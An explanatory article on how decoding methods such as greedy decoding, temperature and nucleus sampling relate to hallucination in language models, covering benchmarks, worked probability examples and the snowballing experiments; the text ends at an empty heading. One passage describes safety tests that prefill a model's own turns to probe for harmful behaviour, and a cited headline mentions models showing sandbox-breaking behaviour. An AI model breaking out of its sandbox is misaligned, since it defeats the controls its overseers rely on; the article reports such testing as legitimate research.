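# Decoding dynamics as an explanation of hallucination in language models

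## How a language model writes, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the input or the facts. For example, a model may cite a court ruling that doesn't exist or give a birthplace for someone who never lived.

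Researchers disagree about what causes hallucination. Some attribute it to the way a model writes. The model produces a small piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of the text it continues from, so a bad start may lead it to base the rest of the answer on a falsehood. Others attribute hallucination to the statistics of training, to scoring that rewards guessing, or to the model's failure to recognise when it lacks knowledge. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing in some detail how a model writes.

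### The generation loop

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written in reply. A standard formula then turns the scores into the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one.

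Generation is a loop. The model computes a distribution from the prefix, a decoding procedure picks one token from it, and the program appends that token to the prefix. Then the model computes a fresh distribution from the longer prefix, and so on until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer under the model is the product of the steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

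Nothing in the basic loop deletes a token. A model can write "correction" and carry on differently, but the mistaken words stay in the prefix. Nor does the text of the prefix carry any mark of doubt: a token that had a probability of 10% looks the same, once written, as one that had 99%. (The model's internal activations may retain some trace of the difference, which is a separate matter.)

The loop also runs the same way no matter who wrote the prefix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes safety tests that rely on this, in which an investigator inserts turns in the model's own voice and observes how it continues. In a stronger variant, partial-turn prefill, the investigator writes the opening of an answer and the model completes it. Anthropic uses these tests to look for harmful behaviour, but the technique also suits the study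 of hallucination, because an experimenter can fix the first words of an answer and see how they affect the rest.

Recent models write a good deal before the reader sees anything. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the models learn in training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The chain of thought also consists of tokens, which become part of the prefix of the final answer, so a model can make a false start and correct it within the chain of thought.

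### Decoding methods

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in", where the right answer is 2019. For simplicity, assume that each year is one token and that only five years have any probability. The first column of figures below gives an invented next-token distribution, in percent, and the others show the distribution under four common decoding settings.

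| Next token | Unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 50 | 77 | 34 | 71 | 59 |
| 2018 | 20 | 12 | 21 | 29 | 24 |
| 2020 | 15 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 18 |
| 2021 | 10 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

At each step, greedy decoding picks the most probable token, which is 2019 in this example. It involves no randomness, so in principle the same prefix always gives the same continuation.

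Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. Before the draw, the procedure divides each token's score z by a number T, called the temperature, so that the probability of token i becomes exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. That set can range from one token, when that token is highly probable, to hundreds, when the probability is spread over many tokens.

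Beam search works on several partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them and keeps the few with the highest total probability, and at the end it outputs the most probable text it has found. It therefore looks further ahead than greedy choice, but it still selects text by its probability under the model, and probable text can be false.

High probability does not guarantee readable prose. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, recount early findings that training and decoding for maximum likelihood can produce bland, incoherent or repetitive text. This is one reason chatbots commonly sample. But half of all draws from the unchanged distribution in the table give a wrong year, even though the model ranks the right one first by a wide margin.

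### Where the probabilities come from

Developers build the distribution in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the real tokens before it. The penalty at each position is −log P(the actual next token), which is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 50% and about 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this penalty. The penalty is low when the predictions match the text, and training does not separately check whether the text is true.

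The prefixes in this stage are all or mostly human-written. (Anthropic's training mix for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also includes synthetic data generated by other models.) Either way, the model does not have to continue from its own output until it is in use, and this mismatch is called exposure bias.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and also have it generate answers, which human raters or automated graders score. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the kinds of answer that score well. This stage trains the model on prefixes it generated itself, which should narrow the mismatch left by pretraining. The score usually applies to a complete answer instead of a single token, so whether the model learns to guess or to admit uncertainty depends heavily on how "I don't know" scores against a lucky guess.

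### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no outside stimulus. Ji and colleagues argue that the term suits generated text because hallucinated text also seems to be grounded in something real. Their definition, which they call the most inclusive and standard one, covers generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

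That definition grew out of tasks such as summarising, where there is a source to compare with. Ji and colleagues give the example of an article that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and a summary that dates it to 2021. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, because the output contradicts the source. Another summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. They class this as an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither confirms it nor rules it out. An extrinsic hallucination may well be true, and even useful as background.

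When someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying a source, the answer can only be checked against world knowledge. Ji and colleagues therefore separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with world knowledge. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is faithful but not factual, while one that silently corrects the mistake is factual but not faithful. Anthropic also measures "input hallucination", which covers misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier user turns, separately from factual knowledge.

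Ordinary reasoning errors are a separate category. For example, a model may correctly state that a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 75 minutes, but add wrongly and conclude that it arrives at 10:45. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count logically contradictory content as hallucination along with fabricated content. A narrower usage that excludes reasoning errors is better for a dispute about causes, since the wrong arrival time doesn't come from a missing fact. Some answers contain both kinds of mistake, as when a model gets the sum wrong and then makes up a 9:30 departure to justify it.

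The hardest hallucinations to spot have nothing visibly wrong with them. Take this biography:

> Orla Pensett (1921–1998) was a Scottish botanist. She took her degree at the University of Aberdeen in 1943, at the age of twenty-two, and spent the next eleven years cataloguing mosses in the Cairngorms. Her book *Mosses of the High Corries* appeared in 1954. She retired in 1986, at sixty-five, and died in Braemar twelve years later.

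This biography is an invented example. Neither the botanist nor the book existed, but the prose is fluent, the dates add up, and the details are plausible. Aberdeen has a university, the Cairngorms have mosses, and Braemar is where one might expect such a person to retire. A reader would have to check the passage against other sources to find the error. People often call a text like this coherent, which can refer to three different properties: being probable under the model, being internally consistent, and being true. The biography is false, although it is consistent and a model might well give it a high probability.

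### How often leading models hallucinate

A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions, on what counts as an error, and on how refusals are counted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a widely used test of factual recall, lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

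Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers of any model on the test, 68%, but its net score (correct minus incorrect) is 46. It therefore answers about 22% of all questions incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose net score is 54, gives about 59% correct and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 recalls more than Carbon but also guesses far more. Carbon has the highest net score, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nonetheless presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate.

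Anthropic's own test of Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as Fable 5.1, shows how much turns on willingness to answer. On the public questions of AA-Omniscience, without web access and with abstentions scored as zero, it had a net score of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect. It abstained less often than its predecessor Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and the net result hardly moved. (The figure is not comparable with the 46 above, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Anthropic has also released successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November.)

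Rates on the test have fallen since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, when the lowest was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The rate alone does not show how much of the improvement comes from better knowledge and how much from models abstaining more readily.

Hallucination rates are higher on HalluHard, a benchmark of longer conversations from Swiss and German researchers. It has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, though newer models have since overtaken it. On the research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%,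 which suggests that a model can still add unsupported claims when it has access to the right document.

OpenAI reruns conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that these conversations were chosen to be difficult and that their error rates are far higher than those in everyday use.

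### Three strengths of the claim

"Decoding causes hallucination" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The strongest claim, the creation claim, is that decoding creates hallucinations that the model's distributions did not make unavoidable. The model could have produced a true answer or "I don't know", but the decoding procedure led to a false answer instead. The simplest case is the unlucky draw of 2021 in the Ebola example. Decoding can also create a hallucination without any randomness. Asked about Orla Pensett, a model may give a high probability to the opening "Orla Pensett was", because answers about people so often begin that way, and an admission of ignorance is unlikely after those words. If the creation claim is right, a different decoding procedure on the same model should remove many hallucinations without losing the true answers.

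According to the selection claim, which is weaker, the model would have produced some falsehood anyway, and decoding only determines which one. If the model has no information about Pensett and does not abstain, one sample might describe her as a botanist from Aberdeen and the next as a sculptor from Leeds. Changing the decoding procedure would then change the content of the errors but leave their frequency about the same.

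The amplification claim is that the first error arises outside the loop, perhaps because training statistics or the scoring of answers favour a plausible guess, and the loop then makes it worse. Once "botanist" is in the prefix, the degree, the mosses and the book are likely continuations. In the best-known version, called snowballing, a model makes a further false claim that supports an earlier one, although it rejects the further claim when asked about it separately. The test is to replace the early error by hand and see whether the later claims improve.

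Amplification is compatible with either of the other two, and different hallucinations may arise in different ways. Lamba and colleagues sort causes into data, training and inference (the stage at which a model generates text), but they allow for combinations. For example, gaps in the training data can interact with unstable decoding to produce a compound error. An experiment that changes only the decoding can therefore reduce hallucinations without showing where they began.

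## The case that good next-word choices can add up to a bad answer

For the creation claim to hold, something in the loop must lead a model away from a better answer that it could have given. The main candidate is the short view of the decoding procedure, which picks each token by its probability at that step and does not compare complete answers. Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. The model writes one token at a time, and the decoding procedure chooses each token from the distribution for the current prefix alone.
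2. A token can have a high probability even though no complete answer that begins with it does.
3. Once the token is in the prefix, the loop does not revise it.
4. The model can therefore finish with a poorly supported answer after an opening that it strongly favoured.

Premise 2 is a point of arithmetic, and premises 1 and 3 describe the basic loop. Beam search, chains of thought and diffusion language models are partial exceptions to that loop. Diffusion language models fill in a masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

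### The university example

Suppose someone asks a model where a little-known engineer studied, and the reply can begin with "The" or "MIT". "The" has a probability of 0.6 and can lead to five universities, each with a probability of 0.2 after "The". "MIT" has a probability of 0.4 and ends the answer. Each of the five answers that begin with "The" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

Greedy decoding picks "The" because its probability is 0.6, while that of "MIT" is 0.4. Five universities are then equally likely at the next step, so whichever one it picks, the finished answer has a probability of 0.12, less than a third of the probability of "MIT".

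The figure of 0.6 is correct, because a token's probability is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it, and here five incompatible answers begin with "The". Greedy decoding compares these totals, although the user will get only one of the answers. The word "The" contains no information about the engineer, so its high probability does not indicate confidence in a fact.

In this example the second step is uncertain, since the best option has a probability of only 0.2. An answer can also have a low probability when every token in it has a high one. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.12. But a long answer can usually be worded in many other ways, so the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of how probable its claims are. This can be true of short answers too. If one of the five universities were "The Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the claim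 that she studied at MIT would have a probability of 0.52, divided between two wordings.

"MIT" may also be false. If the model is well calibrated, then over many questions like this one "MIT" will be right 40% of the time and the greedy answer 12%. That is an improvement, but "MIT" will still be false in six cases out of ten. For this particular engineer, the truth may well be one of the other five universities. Greedy decoding then has a one in five chance of giving the right answer, while a search that reliably finds the most probable answer has no chance. The argument by premises therefore establishes only what is probable under the model, and a conclusion about truth requires a further step.

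In another version of the argument, the trouble starts with an unlikely token instead of a strongly preferred one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, offers a mathematical interpretation, not an experimental result, that describes hallucination as a drift. Sampling happens to pick a low-probability token that still reads naturally, later predictions build on it, and the answer moves away from the facts. Krishnamurthy argues that transformers (the network design behind most current language models) neither correct nor greatly amplify such a deviation, so it persists.

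The two versions imply opposite effects of lowering the temperature. A lower temperature should prevent many hallucinations if unlikely tokens start them, but cause more if strongly preferred openings do, because it makes those openings even more common.

### The chain-rule objection

The product of steps that gives the probability of a whole answer is an instance of the chain rule of probability:

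p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

Here x is a complete text, xₜ is its token at position t, and x₍<t₎ is all the tokens before that position. The rule is the basis for an objection to describing choices as locally good but globally inconsistent. Multiplying any model's next-token probabilities gives each complete text exactly one probability, and these probabilities add up to one as long as generation always ends. One model's conditional probabilities therefore always define one consistent distribution over complete texts, called the joint distribution.

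Conversely, the product rule can break any joint distribution into conditionals of this kind, as Wang, Che and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*. So in principle, writing from left to right does not restrict which distribution over answers a model can represent.

Plain sampling also respects the joint distribution. In the university example, it returns "MIT" 40% of the time and each of the other answers 12% of the time, matching the probabilities of the complete answers. "Not globally consistent" must therefore mean that the decoding rule distorts the joint distribution, that the model has learned the wrong conditionals, or that a text is probable but untrue.

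### When the decoding rule distorts the distribution

The table shows how often different rules would return each answer in the university example, in percent.

| Decoding rule | "MIT" | Each of the five other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40 | 12 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 100 for the one that wins the tie |
| Temperature 0.5 at each token | 31 | 14 |
| Temperature 0.5 on complete answers | 69 | 6 |
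| Beam search keeping two texts | 100 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, the procedure squares each probability and rescales the results. Applying it token by token increases the lead of "The" over "MIT" before the five-way split, so "MIT" becomes less likely. Applying it to complete answers instead would increase the lead of "MIT" over each rival. Ordinary decoding software works token by token, so in this case a setting people choose for caution moves the output away from the model's best-supported answer.

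Top-k and nucleus sampling cause a subtler distortion, because they rescale the remaining probabilities more at steps where the discarded tokens had more probability. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-letter alphabet to show that this can reverse the ranking of two texts. The toy model starts with *a* (0.8) or *b* (0.2). After *a* it gives *b* a probability of 0.1, and after *b* it gives all four letters 0.25. The text *ab* therefore has a probability of 0.08, and *ba* has 0.05. With k = 2, *ab* stays at 0.08, but after *b* top-k sampling drops two of the four letters and doubles the probabilities of the others, which raises *ba* to 0.10.

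Discarding the same tokens but rescaling only once, over all complete texts, avoids the distortion. Nobody can compute this directly because there are infinitely many texts, so Gareev and colleagues approximated it by drawing whole texts in the ordinary way and then accepting or rejecting each one to cancel the bias. They tried both ways of rescaling on four small Pythia models (open research models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and scored the output with MAUVE, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely machine-written text resembles human writing.

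The undistorted version did worse in most settings. For the largest model, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, it scored 0.11 against 0.51 for the ordinary version. Its texts tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Ordinary truncation barely rescales the highly probable tokens in a repetitive loop, so other texts become more probable relative to the loop. Rescaling over complete texts removes that relative increase. Restoring the model's own ranking of complete texts therefore doesn't improve the output by itself. But the experiment tested the quality of open-ended text, not its truth, so the distortion may still make text less accurate.

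### Search errors and model errors

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the decoder fails to find the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, where the model gives a higher probability to a worse translation. In the university example, choosing "The" is a search error, while ranking "MIT" above the true answer would be a model error if "MIT" is false.

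Measuring search errors requires knowing the most probable text, and the number of possible texts is enormous. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exhaustively for the most probable translation. Every added token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Their program could therefore abandon any partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran the program on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German, and compared the results with those of the standard methods. BLEU, in the table, is a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

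| Method | Missed the most probable translation | BLEU | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 29.3 | 0% |
| Beam search keeping ten texts | 57.7% | 30.3 | 0% |
| Exact search | 0% | 2.1 | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. If a good translation has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 80%, its total probability is only about 1.2%. A model that assigns a 2% probability to stopping at the first token therefore ranks the empty translation higher. Greedy decoding and beam search avoided empty translations only because they failed to find the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such a model works only with the right amount of search error.

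They then checked whether search errors hurt translation quality when length was held fixed. On a subset of sentences, they forced exact search to return a translation as long as the one from beam search. Both methods scored 37.0, so finding the most probable text of that length did not improve the score. A larger and better-trained model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

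These were specialised translation models, much smaller than today's chatbots, and an empty translation isn't a hallucination. But the result shows that a more probable output isn't necessarily a better one. The university example depends on the assumption that it is, since "MIT" is presented there as the better answer that decoding missed.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this question in chat models in *Reflection-Window Decoding*. They first prove that greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer of a given length even when the model's conditional probabilities are perfect. When this happens, even the most probable next token at some later step must have a probability below a certain bound. In the university example, this is the step where the best option's probability drops to 0.2. Such a drop doesn't prove that greedy decoding has missed the best answer, since the probability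 can also be low because there are several good ways to continue.

Their method uses this sign to decide when to go back, so premise 3 no longer applies. It measures how widely the next-token distribution spreads. If the spread exceeds a threshold for four tokens in a row, the method deletes those tokens and replaces them using a short beam search. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Phi-3-Medium answered 78.14% of questions correctly with greedy decoding and 78.15% with the new method. With full beam search it answered only 76.44% correctly, although beam search usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding.

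The new method beat top-k and nucleus sampling at temperature 1 on all four models that Tang and colleagues tested, by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The largest gain was for Phi-3-Medium, from 71.97% to 74.73%. But greedy decoding scored even higher on that model, which suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding bad random draws. In open-ended conversation with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, the method had a 66.67% win rate against greedy decoding, with GPT-4o as the judge. However, GPT-4o's preference for a reply doesn't show that the reply contains fewer false claims.

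### Wrong conditionals and probable falsehoods

A model can also go wrong without any distortion, because it has learned the wrong probabilities. Suppose a perfectly trained model would give the engineer's real university a probability of 0.9 after "The". That answer would have an overall probability of 0.54, and "The" would be the right opening. The actual model's error is then in the second step, where it spreads its probability evenly over five names. Its conditional probabilities still define a consistent joint distribution, but that distribution is wrong, and no search through it will recover the missing knowledge.

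Wang and colleagues identify exposure bias as one source of wrong next-token probabilities. A wrong token can produce a prefix unlike anything in the training data, and the model's predictions are less reliable after such a prefix. They propose a training method that uses samples from the model itself and scores whole sequences as well as single tokens. The method improved on comparable ones in language modelling and translation, but those tests measure how well a model fits text, not whether its statements are true.

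The chain rule also allows contradictions between prompts. A model may give "MIT" a probability of 40% when asked where the engineer studied, but give "yes" only 10% when asked whether she studied at MIT. The chain rule doesn't require these probabilities to agree, because the two questions are different prefixes. They can belong to a consistent distribution over texts even though they would be inconsistent as beliefs about the engineer.

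Even a model that has learned the distribution of human text perfectly can produce falsehoods, because people write false things, and because a plausible biography like that of Orla Pensett can be probable without being true. Krishnamurthy defines a model's hallucination rate in a way that makes the gap visible:

hallucination rate = E[1 − V(c(y))]

Here y is an answer the model generates, c(y) is the claim it makes, and V is a verifier that gives 1 to a supported claim and 0 to a clear falsehood. E is the average over prompts and the model's answers. Changing the temperature or the truncation rule changes how often each answer appears, so it can change the hallucination rate without changing the model. But the verifier is outside the model, and greedy decoding, beam search and the sampling rules rank text by probability, so they reduce hallucination only to the extent that the true answers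 are also the probable ones.

### What temperature and sampling rules do to accuracy

Experiments are needed to show to what extent good next-word choices add up to bad answers. The early ones used models without assistant training. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling after finding that plain sampling produced incoherent text that had little to do with the prompt. Nucleus sampling solved this quality problem, but its effect on factual accuracy was not obvious.

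Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared factual errors under different decoding methods in models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence to continue and measured the share of named entities (people, places, dates and so on) in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This error rate was lower with greedy decoding than with nucleus sampling at every model size. For the largest model, it was 20.9% with greedy decoding and 33.3% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. The result supports the version of the argument in which errors come from sampling unlikely tokens, as when one unlucky draw turns a correct date of birth into a wrong one.

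However, greedy decoding often made the largest model repeat itself. One continuation about lung cancer kept repeating the same sentence about the number of new cases. Such repetition also makes the error rate harder to interpret, because a text that repeats one correct statement contains few other claims that could be wrong.

To get both accuracy and variety, Lee and colleagues proposed factual-nucleus sampling. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, when few continuations are still true, than at the start, when almost anything could follow. Their rule therefore shrinks the nucleus as a sentence goes on and resets it at the next one:

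pₜ = max{ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹}

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, sampling starts from tokens that cover 90% of the probability and narrows to 30% by the twelfth token. In the university example, this leaves the choice between "The" and "MIT" fairly open and restricts later choices more. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the error rate fell from 52.4% with ordinary nucleus sampling to 42.1%. Greedy decoding had a slightly lower error rate, 39.9%, but produced far more repetition. *REAL Sampling* (2024) described the same trade-off for ordinary nucleus sampling, in which a lower threshold gives more factual but less varied text.

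Recent models are less sensitive, at least at the usual settings. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares thirteen models in a controlled experiment. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 under plain sampling, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, while the other seven lost at most 10. For those seven, no truncation rule improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, either on MMLU-Pro or on school mathematics problems. For the first six, every truncation rule helped at 1.3. How much harm sampling does, and whether truncation helps, therefore depends largely on the model.

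In other tests, temperature had a small effect on most models. In *MemoReason* (2026), the open model OLMo-3-7B answered 69.67% of factual questions correctly at temperature 0 and 69.42% at 0.5, a difference well within the margin of error. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) scored how closely answers matched the reference answers. For most models, the score changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, but the older Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

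These figures are averages, which can hide facts that the model stores only weakly. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) measures how firmly a model stores a fact by raising the temperature until the model loses confidence in its answer. The measure combines this "breaking" temperature with how widely the probability spreads. On this view, sampling mainly puts at risk answers in which the model had little confidence to begin with.

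Most of these tests use questions that have an answer. Results are different when the right response is to say there isn't one. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), of the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Roig generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

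Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but higher temperatures reduced fabrication in most models. Endless loops were up to 48 times as frequent at temperature 0 as at 1.0. These results go against the common advice to set the temperature to zero when facts matter.

The university example suggests a possible explanation. Suppose a model gives 60% to an opening that leads to an invented answer and 40% to one that leads to "the documents do not mention this". Greedy decoding would fabricate every time, while plain sampling would do so only 60% of the time. The strongly preferred opening would then create the hallucination, as the argument by premises predicts. If the percentages were reversed, greedy decoding would never fabricate, but sampling would 40% of the time. DeepSeek V3.1 fits this second pattern. It fabricated comparatively rarely, and on one type of hardware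 its fabrication rate rose from 6.35% to 8.43% as the temperature increased. This explanation is a conjecture, because overall rates do not show how the models' answers began.

Temperature also affected accuracy much less than the choice of model did. For six models that Roig compared in detail, overall accuracy varied by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points across the four temperatures, while the best and worst of the 35 models differed by 72 points.

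### What better search can repair

Better search helps when the true answer is also the most probable complete answer and the decoding rule missed it. This is the case in the Ebola example, where sampling happened to draw "2021", and in the university question if the engineer really did go to MIT. The creation claim is correct for errors like these, and changing the decoding rule can remove them without adding any knowledge to the model.

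If the most probable answer is false, better search produces it more consistently. Sampling would occasionally give a different answer, and users might take the disagreement between samples as a warning. Lee and colleagues looked at the mistakes their largest model made under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. The model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks. In another case it described the actor Samuel Witwer's father as a Lutheran minister. Lee and colleagues trace both kinds of error to wrong associations between things that appear in similar contexts in the training data.

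Search doesn't help when the model has no idea of the answer either. If ten birthplaces have a probability of 8% each, whichever one the decoder picks is probably wrong. The remaining 20% may all belong to admissions of ignorance, but if it is split among "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and a dozen other wordings, each of them may rank below every birthplace. Adding up the probabilities of these wordings would make admitting ignorance the model's most probable response, but this requires recognising which texts mean the same thing, which can't be determined from their probabilities.

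Lee and colleagues also roughly compare changing the decoding with changing the model. They continued training the 530-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, putting the article's title before every sentence and applying the training loss only to the second half of each sentence. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, this training cut the error rate from 33.3% to 18.3%, lower than the original model's rate with greedy decoding. With factual-nucleus sampling, the rate fell further to 14.5%.

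## How an early wrong answer can commit the model to more

After a decoding rule picks a bad opening, the model can still correct it in the next sentence. Often, it instead makes up details that support the mistake. This is called commitment, because the tokens already written constrain the rest of the answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) was the first to demonstrate that a model will support a mistake even with claims it would otherwise reject.

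### The snowballing experiments

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, and all the questions in a set had the same correct answer. In the first set, the question was whether a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the answer was always yes. In the second, it was whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the answer was always no. Each question in the third set included a list of twelve one-way flights between fourteen cities. The question was whether a series of these flights led from one given city to another, and the answer was always no.

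Using questions with a fixed correct answer made mistakes easy to check. A model that wrongly calls a prime number composite has to justify this with a factorisation, and any such factorisation is false. Likewise, a model that wrongly answers "Yes" to the other questions goes on to name a senator who doesn't fit the question or a flight that isn't on the list.

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment in April and May 2023 on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, with greedy decoding. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. Whenever either model answered incorrectly, it went on to justify the answer. The researchers extracted the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, where the earlier answer was no longer in the prefix.

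For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

GPT-4 also claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, but it repeated the claim when asked about it separately. The error therefore looks like an ordinary false belief, so Zhang and colleagues did not count it as snowballing.

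| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |

ChatGPT rejected an average of 67% of its own false supporting claims across the three sets, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (The paper gives 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators and uses that figure in the average, but its counts, 98 out of 153, come to 64.1%.) GPT-4 gave more wrong answers than ChatGPT on every set, although it was the stronger model in general use.

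When asked, for example, whether a senator from New Hampshire had ever attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale. It said he had graduated from Bowdoin College and later gone to law school at the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately about his alma mater, it rejected Pennsylvania and named Bowdoin. Its original answer had already included the correct college, and the invented time at law school made that fact consistent with the opening "Yes".

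### Temperature, beam search and step-by-step prompting

Raising the temperature hardly helped. At 0.6 and 0.9, ChatGPT still got nearly 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 more than 80%, and the share of snowballed claims never fell by much more than two percentage points. This suggests that the models gave most of their wrong opening answers a high probability. If "Yes" and "No" had been almost equally likely, random sampling would have pulled the error rates towards 50%.

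Zhang and colleagues argue that top-k and nucleus sampling would not help either, because the tokens these methods discard include those that would begin a response without answering right away.

Beam search could in principle avoid committing to an early wrong answer, because it keeps several possible openings while the explanations develop. OpenAI's service did not offer it, but *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024), the expanded conference version, includes a test on an open model, Llama-2-70B-chat. With ten partial texts kept at once, the error rate fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on primes but rose from 53% to 73% on senators. The average over all three sets stayed at 66.7%.

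Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When the question ended with "Let's think step by step", the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Neither model made any mistakes on the senator questions. Over all 1,500 questions, the number of snowballed claims from GPT-4 fell from 1,086 to 55. But GPT-4 gave only 58 wrong answers with this prompt, so nearly all of them still came with a claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately.

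Snowballing can also start midway through the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three onward flights from a city that had only two. In the next step it chose the nonexistent flight, although in a separate session it recognised that there was no such flight.

Step-by-step prompting was also less reliable than the first results suggested. It left Llama-2-70B-chat's average error rate unchanged at about 67%. Zhang and colleagues then put three problems in each question, such as which of three states had ever had a senator from a certain university. Even with the step-by-step prompt, ChatGPT got 60% of these questions wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong, again committing to answers too early.

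### Results on later models

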